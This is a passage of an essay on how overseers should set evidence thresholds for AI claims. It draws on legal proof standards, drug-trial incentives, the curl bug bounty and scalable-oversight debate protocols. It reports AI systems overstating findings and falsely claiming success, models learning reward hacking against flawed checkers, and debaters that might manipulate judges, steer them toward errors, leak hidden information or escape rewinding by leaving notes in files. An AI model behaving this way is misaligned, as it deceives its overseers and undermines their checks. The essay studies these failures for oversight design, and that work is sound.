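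Courts have a similar worry about using a defendant's past conduct as evidence. Enoch and colleagues compare such evidence to statistics about a single person. They draw on the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico's argument that it does little to deter a crime because it is already fixed when the person decides whether to commit it. They add that it does give people a reason not to acquire a bad record in the first place. An AI agent's record could similarly give it a reason to make accurate claims if its training made it respond to the prospect of losing trust, but the agent would have little such reason when making what it expected to be its last claim.

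The engineer can also use both kinds of evidence. Running the second agent's test on the first agent's patch would raise the odds from 99 to 1 to 1,089 to 1 and cut the expected cost of a faulty release from $900 to about $80, so the test is worth running if it costs less than about $820. If it costs more than that and the record is well established, the record alone may be enough.

### Claims with many parts

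An agent moving customer records to a new database might report that all ten steps succeeded. If each step is 95% likely to be right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. An engineer who accepts any step that is at least 90% likely to be right would accept all ten and have about a 40% chance of a faulty database.

Lawyers call this the *conjunction paradox*. In one of Cheng's examples, a plaintiff has to show that a driver was negligent, that the negligence caused a crash and that the crash injured the plaintiff's neck. If these claims are independent and each is 60% likely, each meets the civil standard, but the chance that all three are true is 21.6%.

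Cheng's solution is to compare the plaintiff's whole story with each rival story separately. If two independent elements are each 60% likely, the plaintiff's story has a probability of 36%. The two stories in which exactly one element is false have 24% each, and the story in which both are false has 16%. The plaintiff wins because no single rival is more probable. Allen and Stein, in *Evidence, Probability, and the Burden of Proof*, reply that the rivals' combined probability still matters even if a court considers them one at a time. If two independent elements are each 70% likely, the whole claim is 49% likely, and a court that decided 100 such cases for the plaintiff would get about 51 wrong.

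This objection is decisive for the engineer. The account in which all ten steps worked is 19 times as likely as any other single account, such as the one in which only step four failed. But a failure at any step could corrupt the records, so the engineer has to add up the chances of every way the move could have gone wrong.

Pardo and Allen hope to avoid the paradox by having jurors judge each side's story as a whole. Di Bello shows that a probability rule can also avoid it by applying the threshold to the whole claim. Wittlin argues in *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* that relative plausibility doesn't escape the conjunction problem either, but that the problem doesn't seriously threaten accuracy under either theory.

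Schwartz and Sober also think the problem is smaller than it looks, because the elements of a legal claim are usually connected, and proving one makes the others more likely. The steps in an agent's work are often connected too. If the main danger is that the agent misunderstood the database's format, the steps will tend to succeed or fail together. If each of ten steps is 95% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right could be anywhere from 50% to 95%, depending on how the failures are related.

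If the ten steps are independent, each would have to be about 99% likely to be right for the whole claim to be 90% likely. With 100 steps, each would have to be about 99.9% likely. Testing the finished result is usually easier. Suppose the engineer compares the old and new databases with a check that a correct copy always passes and a faulty one passes one time in eleven. A pass would raise the chance that all ten steps were right from 60% to 94%, without the engineer inspecting any of them.

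## How the threshold changes what gets claimed

A company that knows its drug is useless can still pay for a clinical trial and hope the drug is approved by chance. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical trial that costs $10 million and leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of good ones. If approval is worth $100 million, the maker of a useless drug can expect $5 million from the trial, half of what it costs. If approval is worth $1 billion, the maker can expect $50 million, an average profit of $40 million. If companies ran trials on 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

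The regulator's test is equally strict in both cases. In the first case every approved drug works, because nobody tests a useless one. Here the base rate depends on the overseer's own threshold and on how much the claimant gains from acceptance, whereas earlier sections treated it as something the overseer either knows or doesn't.

### When bluffing pays

Let C be the cost of making a claim, R the value of having it accepted and α the false acceptance rate. A bluff brings in αR on average, so it doesn't make a profit when

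α ≤ C/R

*Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (Shi, Bates and Wainwright, 2024) credits the economist Aleksey Tetenov with this bound. Neyman and Pearson left the choice of α to the investigator, and the bound gives a reason to choose a particular value. In the example, α can be as high as 10% when approval is worth $100 million, but only 1% when it is worth $1 billion.

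Bates and colleagues apply the same reasoning to simplified versions of the rules at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They assume that final-stage trials cost $50 million. Bluffing becomes profitable when approval is worth more than that cost divided by the chance that a placebo passes.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Bluffing pays if approval is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
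| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | $80 billion |
| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | $1 billion |

The last rule is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. Other researchers have weighed the harms to patients and recommended false approval rates from 1% to 30%, depending on the type of drug. Bates and colleagues object that this calculation ignores how a looser standard would change which drugs companies test. An overseer who applies the expected-cost rule to past claims can make the same mistake, because a threshold that suited those claims may attract worse ones.

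The table probably overstates the temptation, because a placebo has to earn those billions after approval. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) considers a placebo earning that much unlikely, since doctors and safety monitoring would usually expose a drug that doesn't work.

### Scoring the evidence

A single α can't suit every drug when some approvals are worth a hundred times as much as others. Bates and colleagues propose limiting how much a company may earn according to the strength of its evidence. They measure that strength with an *e-value*, a score that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the claim is false. A company that spends C on a trial may earn at most C times its score. A useless drug therefore earns, on average, no more than the trial cost.

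The likelihood ratio is one such score. In the example, a good drug is 16 times as likely to pass as a useless one (80% against 5%) and about 0.21 times as likely to fail (20% against 95%). A useless drug's average score is

0.05 × 16 + 0.95 × 0.21 = 1

The company could then earn up to $160 million if the drug passes and up to $2.1 million if it fails. On average, it could earn up to $10 million from a useless drug and $128 million from a good one.

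A score of 20 for a pass and 0 for a fail also averages 1 for a useless drug, and it raises the good drug's average to $160 million. Bates and colleagues show that if a drug can earn at most R, a company that can choose its own score does best with an all-or-nothing score like this one. That score amounts to the Neyman-Pearson test with α set at C/R.

Companies can also multiply their scores from successive trials. For a useless drug, the product still averages at most 1, even if the company stops as soon as it gets a lucky result, as long as it includes every trial it ran. Scoring a coding agent the same way removes the advantage it gets from retrying until its tests pass.

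The regulator doesn't need to know how many useless drugs exist. If companies can expect to profit from submitting drugs they know are useless, a large enough supply of those drugs will make the scheme do more harm than good. If they can't, the worst outcome is that nobody applies.

However, this protects the regulator only against companies that know their drugs are useless, and most companies are unsure. Shi and colleagues show that a company's decision to apply implies a minimum chance that it thinks its drug works. In the $100 million case, a company needs at least a 10% chance of approval to justify the cost of the trial, so it applies only if it thinks its drug has at least a 6.7% chance of working. If every applicant's drug had exactly that chance, 47% of approved drugs would be useless. Companies that dislike risk would want better odds before applying, which would keep out some of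 these unlikely candidates but also some drugs that work.

A claimant can also be sincerely wrong. A stake that would deter a bluffer might not deter an AI agent that is 91% sure a patch is sound when the actual chance is 30%.

### Claims that cost almost nothing

Suppose a contractor runs coding agents and earns $500 for each patch that the release engineer accepts. Producing a patch and a confident report costs 50 cents. To make bluffing unprofitable just by raising the threshold, the engineer would have to accept no more than 0.1% of faulty patches. If the engineer's review distinguishes sound patches from faulty ones with a d′ of 2, it would then accept only 14% of the sound ones.

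The engineer could ask for a deposit instead, which the contractor loses if the engineer rejects the patch. With a deposit of D, a bluff doesn't pay when

D ≥ (αR − C) / (1 − α)

At a 5% false acceptance rate, a deposit of about $26 is enough. The engineer then accepts 64% of sound patches, and the contractor still makes about $310 on average from submitting one. To deter the contractor from submitting any patch with less than an even chance of being sound, the deposit has to be about $260, which cuts the average profit on a sound patch to about $225. Contractors with sound but less valuable patches might stop submitting them.

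A penalty for accepted patches that later prove faulty would not punish the contractor for the engineer's false rejections. But it works only if someone discovers the faults. If half of them are discovered, the penalty would have to be $980.

Either scheme works only if the claimant has something to lose. A contractor can lose money, but an AI agent usually can't, so the incentive has to come through the people who run the agent or through its training.

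### True claims that nobody makes

The maker of a good drug can also decide against a trial. If approval is worth only $12 million, an 80% chance of getting it is worth $9.6 million, less than the trial costs. Patients then go without a good drug, but the regulator has no record of a rejection.

Hossain and colleagues count such drugs as false rejections. In their model, companies know how well their drugs work, and decide whether to run a trial and how many patients to enrol. Companies with better drugs expect to gain more from a trial, so for any α, companies apply only if their drug's effectiveness is above a certain level. At one value of α, the *critical threshold*, that level equals the effectiveness of existing treatments.

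If α is below the critical threshold, makers of useless drugs already stay away, so making the test stricter prevents no false acceptances and loses more good drugs. The best α is therefore never below the threshold, whatever the mix of drugs and however bad a false acceptance is. Above the threshold, raising α lets through more good drugs but also more useless ones, so a regulator who thinks false acceptances are much worse than losing good drugs should probably keep α close to the threshold.

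In Bates and colleagues' $100 million case, α could rise from 5% to just under 10% without making a bluff profitable. If the evidence follows the bell-curve model, this would raise the share of good drugs approved from 80% to almost 89%. A trial of the $12 million drug would then be worth running too.

The rejection rate among good drugs that enter trials can be misleading. In one of Hossain and colleagues' simulations, most good drugs were only slightly better than existing treatments. As α rose, many of these drugs entered trials and failed, so good drugs that entered trials were rejected more often even though fewer good drugs were lost overall. An engineer who audits only rejected patches will likewise miss good fixes that were never submitted. If small fixes need a full day of testing, agents' operators may stop submitting them.

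Hossain and colleagues used rough public figures for costs and revenues, and found that the common 5% standard was close to the critical threshold for drugs with typical revenues. For a cancer drug earning about $5 billion, the critical threshold was between 10% and 20%. The match at 5% is weak evidence that regulators chose well, since companies plan their trials and prices around the existing standard. The variation between drugs matters more, because a uniform standard can keep out a cheap, useful drug while tempting the maker of a useless drug with a large market to seek approval.

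### Deterrence and chilling

People also adjust their conduct to the evidence that courts require. The U.S. Supreme Court compared the harm of the two kinds of wrong verdict when it chose standards of proof, but Kaplow objects that this treats the behaviour that leads to trials as fixed. The prospect of liability deters harmful acts, but people may also avoid useful acts for fear of being held liable by mistake. The best standard depends on how many acts of each kind a small change in the standard would discourage, and on how much good or harm those acts do. A court can learn very little about these effects from the probability that a particular defendant is guilty.

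On this view, courts should require only weak evidence if an act is very harmful and easy to deter, and few useful acts resemble it. They should require strong evidence if the harm is small, deterrence hardly works, and many people would give up useful activities for fear of a mistaken ruling.

A stricter standard of evidence can increase the number of mistaken findings. Suppose a company uses an AI monitor to check refund requests for fraud and closes the account of any customer it flags. Honest customers value their accounts at $1,000. If 10% of honest requests lead to closure, a request has an expected cost of $100, so customers ask only if they are owed more than that. If 200 honest customers are owed more than $100 and another 800 are owed between $50 and $100, only the 200 ask, and 20 of them lose their accounts. If a stricter standard lowers the closure rate to 5%, the expected cost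 falls to $50, so all 1,000 ask and 50 lose their accounts.

The company then demands stronger evidence, and the rate of wrongful closure falls to 5%. Asking now has an expected cost of $50, so all 1,000 customers ask and 50 wrongly lose their accounts. If the company also catches 50 fraudsters instead of 60, the share of mistaken closures rises from 25% to 50%.

This doesn't make the stricter standard worse. Another 800 people asked for money they were owed, and 95% of them kept their accounts. Kaplow points out that when a higher threshold has this effect, it is often because fear of punishment no longer deters a lot of useful conduct. The number of wrongful closures is therefore a poor measure of whether the company chose well.

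The same result can also come about through investigations. If police investigate only after a crime, a higher standard of proof weakens deterrence, which leads to more crimes and more investigations. More innocent people then come under suspicion, even though each is less likely to be convicted.

*On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) also finds that it is generally better to raise the penalty and the threshold together. Suppose the evidence has a d′ of 2 and the threshold makes 80% of guilty people and 12% of innocent people liable. Doubling the fine and raising the threshold until only 40% of guilty people are liable leaves their expected fine unchanged. Only 1.2% of innocent people are then liable, so their expected fine falls by about four-fifths. The engineer could likewise set a heavy penalty for false reports by the contractor and require strong evidence before imposing it.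 This stops working once the penalty is more than the contractor can pay.

Kaplow puts drug approvals and licences in a separate category because they mainly concern what happens next. He thinks a regulator should decide them much as a doctor chooses a treatment. The engineer's decision to release a patch belongs in this category too. But Bates and colleagues' example shows that approval standards can also strongly affect who applies, so the engineer should use the cost rule and also consider incentives.

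### The curl bug bounty

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with roughly thirty billion installations. Its maintainers have had to deal with many AI-written claims. From April 2019, the project paid people who reported security vulnerabilities in it. Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, writes that the bounty produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. More than 15% of reports used to be confirmed, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5% as the project received a flood of reports that AI had invented or misled people into writing. According to ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* (2026), seven reports arrived within sixteen hours in January 2026. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

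The maintainers checked reports before paying, so they accepted very few false ones, but they still had to do the checking. A confirmed vulnerability earned more than $1,100 on average. If an AI-written report costs a dollar to produce, it is worth sending even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being right, and at those odds the maintainers have to check about 999 false reports for every correct one.

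curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit made-up reports. Some people had suggested charging a fee for each submission, which would have worked like the contractor's deposit. Stenberg thought that international payments and disputes over them would create more work, and that a fee would put off some people with real findings.

Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that by 22 April the confirmed rate was back to 15–16% and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. These figures imply at least six times as many confirmed vulnerabilities per month.

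AI models also improved over those months, so the end of the bounty may not be the only cause of the change. Almost every report now involves AI, and Stenberg describes most of them as very high quality. The project had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub when the bounty ended, then back on 1 March. Reports dwindled in between, and Stenberg wondered whether the move was partly responsible. Incentives alone would not explain why volume then doubled without a bounty. Money also can't fully explain the earlier flood, since Ruby, Node and Rails paid bounties too and saw no similar surge.

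AI systems still overstated what they had found. On 6 May the maintainers received a report from Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and the security team agreed that one was a vulnerability, of low severity. Of the other four, three described behaviour already documented by curl, and one was an ordinary bug. A security engineer then spent a week examining curl, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues of varying severity. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 12 June 2026 that the project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

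The latest figures come from a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects. On 5 November it sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five, or 11%. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was a false report whose proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The scanner was therefore good at finding faults, with 41 real ones in 45 reports, but bad at judging whether they threatened security. The confirmed rate also depends on curl's threshold, which the team had raised by treating more far-fetched problems as ordinary bugs.

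An overseer who dismissed the scanner because of its exaggerated claims would have missed curl's first high-severity vulnerability since 2023. An Anthropic researcher used the scanner in September to find the flaw, which could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

Good reports, like bad ones, can overwhelm an overseer. curl's maintainers were so overloaded that in July 2026 they refused all vulnerability reports except those from paying customers. Stenberg judged the break a success, though nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited. Since 26 October the project has handled less serious reports in public, partly so that outsiders can help assess them. This means more people check the reports, which raising the threshold can't achieve.

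### When acceptance is the training reward

Developers often train AI models by having a checker grade their answers and rewarding the ones it accepts. If wrong answers and abstentions both earn nothing, even a tiny chance of acceptance makes guessing the better policy, since another attempt takes almost no effort. Training makes whatever earns more reward more common, so a model can learn to guess without planning to bluff.

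Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a *confidence target* in each question's instructions, which might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The scoring is the same as in the test described earlier, except that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is the target. A 75% target therefore means a 3-point penalty. Stating the penalty lets one model adapt to tasks where errors do different amounts of harm. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to adopt such scoring, because a few separate tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

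That proposal assumes that the grader knows the right answer. Real checkers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones, and how these two errors affect training depends on whether they are random. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones at random. Correct answers still earn more reward on average, so training favours them. In a simple model, the speed of learning is proportional to the gap between the two acceptance rates. If the checker accepted only 60% of correct answers, the gap would shrink from 80 points to 50 and training would take 1.6 times as long. Accepting 40% of wrong answers instead would have the same effect.

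*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a similar result and tests it by adding random errors to the grading of programming tasks. Models kept improving as long as the checker accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, and got worse when it accepted wrong answers more often.

Now suppose the checker's 10% false acceptance rate comes instead from a certain phrase. The checker accepts every wrong answer that uses the phrase, which is a tenth of them, and rejects the rest. Answers with the phrase are always rewarded, while correct answers are rewarded 90% of the time, so training favours the phrase. The false acceptance rate was 10% when the developer measured it, but it approaches 100% as more of the wrong answers use the phrase.

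Experiments on mathematics problems have found both effects. *TinyV* (2025) found that the checker had wrongly rejected over 38% of the model's responses in a widely used data set. Adding a small model to catch these false rejections made training faster and improved the results. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (2025) found that checkers with fixed rules rejected correct answers written in unexpected formats. Replacing them with an AI checker reduced these rejections, but some AI checkers accepted meaningless text, and the model in training learned to produce it. A developer choosing between the two should therefore look at which wrong answers a checker accepts, as well as how many.

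False rejections can do lasting damage too if they fall on honest reports. Suppose an agent can't finish a task. Admitting this earns 0, while falsely claiming success earns 1 if the checker accepts the claim, which it does 10% of the time. The false claim earns 0.1 on average, so training favours it. By the deposit formula, deducting a little over 0.11 points for each rejected claim would make admitting failure the better choice. No such deduction would deter a false claim that the checker always accepts, so the developer would have to find and fix that flaw.

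## Error guarantees in debate and interactive proofs

A checker that wrongly accepts 10% of false claims today may accept nearly all of them once training leads a model to make the ones that pass. Since the 1980s, theoretical computer scientists have studied limits on error that hold whatever the claimant does. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier questions a powerful, untrusted prover, then accepts or rejects its claim. In AI oversight, the overseer is the verifier and the AI system is the prover.

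Suppose a colour-blind engineer holds two balls that look identical to them, and an AI system with a camera claims that one is red and the other green. The engineer hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the system whether they changed places. The system can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but if they are the same it can only guess, and will be right half the time however capable it is. The engineer can therefore test the claim without seeing the colours.

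### Completeness and soundness

An interactive proof comes with two guarantees, each of which limits one kind of error:

- *Completeness* of c means that if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts with a probability of at least c. The false rejection rate is then at most 1 − c.
- *Soundness* of s means that if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with a probability of at most s, whatever strategy the prover uses. The false acceptance rate is then at most s.

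The test with the balls has c = 1 and s = 1/2. Completeness covers only provers that follow the protocol, so the verifier may reject a true claim if the prover argues for it badly. Soundness covers every strategy a prover could use, including those nobody has thought of. It is therefore a stronger guarantee than a bound estimated from past false claims, which holds only if future false claims resemble them.

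### What repetition can and cannot fix

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which true claims always pass and false ones pass at most a third of the time. An overseer can run it ten times with fresh random choices and accept only claims that pass every time. A false claim then passes with probability at most (1/3)^10, or 1 in 59,049, while true claims still always pass. Theorists call this *amplification*, and it avoids the usual trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones because each round adds evidence.

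If true claims sometimes fail, requiring a claim to pass ten runs in a row is too strict. With a protocol that accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones on each run, only 0.6% of true claims would pass all ten. The overseer should instead take a majority vote across runs, and would need about 130 runs to bring both error rates down to 1%.

Repetition doesn't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Suppose a claim about refunds depends on whether a payments library rounds half a penny up, and the engineer judging the claim wrongly believes that it does. A false claim that relies on this belief will pass every round. If 2% of false claims rely on mistakes like this, ten rounds will nearly eliminate the other false acceptances, but the judge will still accept about 2% of false claims.

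Most theorems in this field define the right answer as the one that human judgement would support if people examined every step. Under this definition, such cases aren't errors, and a protocol that reproduces the engineer's mistake about rounding still meets its guarantee.

### Debate

Classic results on interactive proofs allow a weak verifier to check enormous computations, but only those with an exact mathematical description. Whether a contract is fair or a code change is safe depends partly on human judgement, which nobody can write out in that form. Theorists therefore treat human judgement as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. The main classic theorems are false for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*.

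In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, which adds a second prover. One AI system, by convention called Alice, defends a claim before a judge, and another, Bob, attacks it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large code change. Bob says that one function returns the wrong value, and Alice defends the function by tracing through it. Bob then disputes a single call to a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the production system runs a different version. The judge only has to look up the version and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

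The 2024 paper proves that a simple form of debate works under certain assumptions. Alice writes out every step of her work, Bob points to one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks that step. If Alice's work is correct, Bob has no wrong step to point to. If her conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and an honest Bob will find it. The honest side therefore always wins if the judge never errs, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the work. The debate is "doubly efficient" because the honest debater also needs little more computation than the task itself, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

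*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge can decide a debate about a computation with s logic gates by reading log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits, of which 20 identify the gate that one debater disputes and three give its output and two inputs. This result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who reads those bits correctly.

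Human judges disagree with one another, so the 2024 paper also treats each answer as random. Alice might predict that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a certain study. If Bob objects, the judge polls people and checks whether the share is close to her prediction. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and amplification can raise that rate. The result must not be too sensitive to small changes in the judges' answers. An average over many people satisfies this condition, but a result that flips whenever one person changes their answer does not.

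The number of human answers is fixed but large. Even if a small shift in the judges' probabilities moves the final probability by no more than the same amount, the protocol as written needs about 20 million answers to settle one objection. The theorem shows how the work required grows with the task, but it doesn't show that the protocol is practical.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the AI systems can write out their work in steps that people could judge, and can predict those judgements accurately. Training would also have to find the honest strategy that the theorem proves exists. Their plan uses no human judge after training. The overseer accepts Alice's answer unless Bob objects, so any error that Bob misses leads to a false acceptance.

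### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Writing out every step of an argument may be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned shortcuts from its training data. The model might answer a question quickly, while an argument that people could check would be as long as the data itself. A recursive debate tries to avoid writing out the whole argument. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims, Bob picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach something a person can judge, but Bob has to know which sub-claim is false.

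In debates between people, Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater often can't locate the flaw in a false argument (*Debate update*). Their example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is hard to factor. A quick test can show that it has factors without finding any. Alice falsely claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and none above X. Her opponent Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he would have to make progress on factoring the number to say which. A false argument like this one, whose flaw neither debater can locate, is called an *obfuscated argument*.

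Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. Checking one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error. A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical to the judge, because a dishonest Bob can also claim that it contains an error he can't locate. The judge will therefore tend to accept both arguments or reject both, so the debate has a d′ close to zero for arguments of this kind.

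Barnes and Christiano conceded that a judge could probably learn to recognise the trick with factors, but they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied and found no obvious way to distinguish these from honest arguments. They concluded that an overseer can trust an argument only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

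### Rejecting fragile arguments

The 2025 protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, relies on robustness. Bob gives each sub-claim a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one, and Alice earns points by showing that a probability is too high or too low. If one of 100 sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 99% probability of being true. Alice can't show that any of these probabilities is much too high or too low, so hiding the flaw gains her almost nothing.

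The protocol can reject a true claim whose argument is fragile, because a dishonest Bob can defeat it by assigning slightly low probabilities to many sub-claims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need robustness only for completeness, so even when an argument isn't robust, an honest Bob can still defeat a false claim, on average over the questions. They chose to risk rejecting true claims rather than accepting false ones, since their protocol can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones.

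An overseer who relies on a proven guarantee also relies on the proof being correct. The paper's first version had an error in its main theorem, and the error came from the definition of robustness. Three of the authors found and corrected it, and the revised paper is dated July 2026.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, obtain a guarantee that holds for every question, not only on average. They consider a claim that the judge would accept if most of 99 papers supported it. Suppose the claim is false, so at most 49 papers support it, but Alice says 66 do. She must be wrong about at least 17 of them, so Bob has about a one in four chance of catching her by checking one at random. If she says exactly 50 papers support the claim, she may be wrong about only one, in which case his chance falls to one in 50.

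In their protocol, Bob wins immediately if he shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. They measure this with a number ρ, called *fractional block sensitivity*. A well-chosen random check of a false argument finds an error with a probability of at least 1/ρ. With 66 supporting papers ρ is about 4, and with 50 it is 50. If an argument has d layers of sub-claims, one run of the debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least

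1/ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and five layers, a single run has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching the error, so about 3,070 runs give a 95% chance of catching it. If each claim has 99 sub-claims, checking every claim in the bottom layer would take 9.5 billion judgements.

The limit on ρ works like a threshold. Raising the limit lets more true claims through, but the overseer must then run more debates to keep false acceptances equally rare. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers.

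This is a problem for the release engineer, because a claim that every one of q steps is correct has ρ = q. Release claims often have this form, since one bad file can break a payments system. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that Alice supply enough overlapping tests that her case doesn't depend on any single test. They also suggest using machine-checked proofs for the parts that need exact reasoning, and debate for the rest.

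Experimenters have to make similar choices when they write instructions for a judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instructs an AI judge to mark a mathematical solution as incorrect if it cites an advanced result without proving it. This rule stops a model from winning with an invented theorem, but it also makes the judge reject correct solutions that cite a real one without proof.

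### Proofs without an honest opponent

Debate assumes that the two AI systems are equally capable and that one of them is honest. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and return to a single prover. Efficient proofs of this kind can't exist for every computation that uses human judgement, so the paper studies special cases, including *ε-robust* computations, whose result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers change.

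Robustness makes spot checks effective. If the prover reports how people would answer each question and its final result is false, more than a fraction ε of the reported answers must be wrong. If ε is 1%, checking 110 of them at random leaves at most a one in three chance of missing every error. If ε is 10%, 11 checks are enough to meet the same limit.

The prover could cheat by adjusting its reports to fit the questions it has already heard. Guan and colleagues prevent this by restoring the prover to a saved state before each question, so that it can't remember the others. In an experiment with a simple image classifier in place of the human judge, the verifier consulted the classifier about 76 times, even for a computation that used it 67 million times. The probability of accepting a false claim was at most about one in a trillion. This guarantee fails if the prover can store information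 somewhere that the verifier doesn't restore, as a coding agent could by leaving itself a note in a file.

### When the judge is wrong

Those spot checks compare the prover's reports with the judge's answers, so they can't reveal the judge's own mistakes. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a debate protocol that allows for such mistakes. It assumes that judges are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on any set of questions up to that fraction.

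If the assumption holds, an honest Bob with unlimited computing power can use this allowance to correct every mistake the judge makes. A dishonest Bob can use it to overturn correct answers, so Alice wins only if her argument would survive any changes to a fraction ε of the answers.

In the example with 99 papers, suppose the judge decides whether each paper supports the claim, and the 99 questions count equally towards Bob's allowance. The table shows how many supporting papers Alice needs to be sure of keeping a majority.

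| ε | Answers Bob may replace | Supporting papers Alice needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 50 |
| 5% | 4 | 54 |
| 10% | 9 | 59 |
| 20% | 19 | 69 |

A larger ε protects against more of the judge's mistakes but causes more true claims to be rejected. When ε is 10%, Alice loses with a true claim that 55 papers support. A claim that requires all 99 answers to be "yes" fails once ε is just over 1%, because Bob can then replace one answer.

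If ε is too small, the judge accepts some false claims. Suppose only 45 papers support the claim, but the judge wrongly counts ten more. With ε at 5%, Bob can correct only four of the ten mistakes, so Alice wins 51 to 48.

The size of Bob's allowance also depends on which questions it is a fraction of. People might misjudge only 1% of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters could steer the debate towards that 1%. The judge might then be wrong about most of the questions that come up in debates, and an allowance of 1% of those questions would be far too small. If the allowance is a fraction of the questions people normally receive, it could be too large. The 99 questions about one claim may be such a tiny share of that total that Bob could replace all 99 answers, and Alice could never win.

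An overseer can see which questions trained debaters ask, but may not know what the ordinary mix of questions looks like. Irving notes that in either case, a judge error rate below ε remains an assumption.

Bob also can't list every answer he would replace, because there are too many possible questions. Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff decides whether to reject the judge's answer to each question, and the protocol tests him on random questions to make sure he doesn't reject too many. Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

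### How to choose ε

Wei Dai, commenting on Irving's post, asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments could verify, but for many important questions, nobody has correct answers to compare with the judge's. Dai also doubted that many arguments would survive. If the debate were about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, the relevant questions would be a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob could overturn all the relevant answers.

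Irving replied with two ways to set ε. One is to give some questions to a larger team with more expertise and time, and measure how often the ordinary judge disagrees with it. If the two agree on all of 299 randomly sampled questions, the overseer can be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 1%. But the team may share some of the judge's mistakes, and the overseer still has to know which mix of questions to sample from.

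The other way is to set ε by what remains competitive rather than what is safe. Developers would raise ε until the AI system stopped making useful progress on a task such as safety research, then lower it a little. Irving said this option "isn't amazing" but expected developers would have to set several safety parameters this way.

This reverses the Neyman-Pearson approach. Developers would decide how many true claims they were willing to reject and accept whatever rate of false acceptance followed. If the work remains useful only when ε is 3% or less, but judges are wrong 8% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply. Tuning for usefulness would not reveal the problem, because it doesn't measure the judges' errors. It does show how much judge error the protocol can tolerate while the work remains useful, and comparing that limit with even a rough estimate of human error would show whether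 the protocol is worth using for the task.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. A debater trained to win might learn to cause such mistakes, so an error rate measured before training could be too low. The 2026 revision of the prover-estimator paper still lists systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

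### From correct verdicts to a safe system

Even if every verdict is correct, the debaters may influence the judge in other ways. An agent defending a sound patch can choose among many true arguments, and might pick those that also persuade the engineer to give it more access. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a version of this problem in doubly-efficient debate. Alice's stated probabilities only have to be approximately right, so she can shade them to convey information about something the judge never asked about. Each report may reveal very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The paper adds a check for persistent bias, which limits the problem but requires more work from the verifier.

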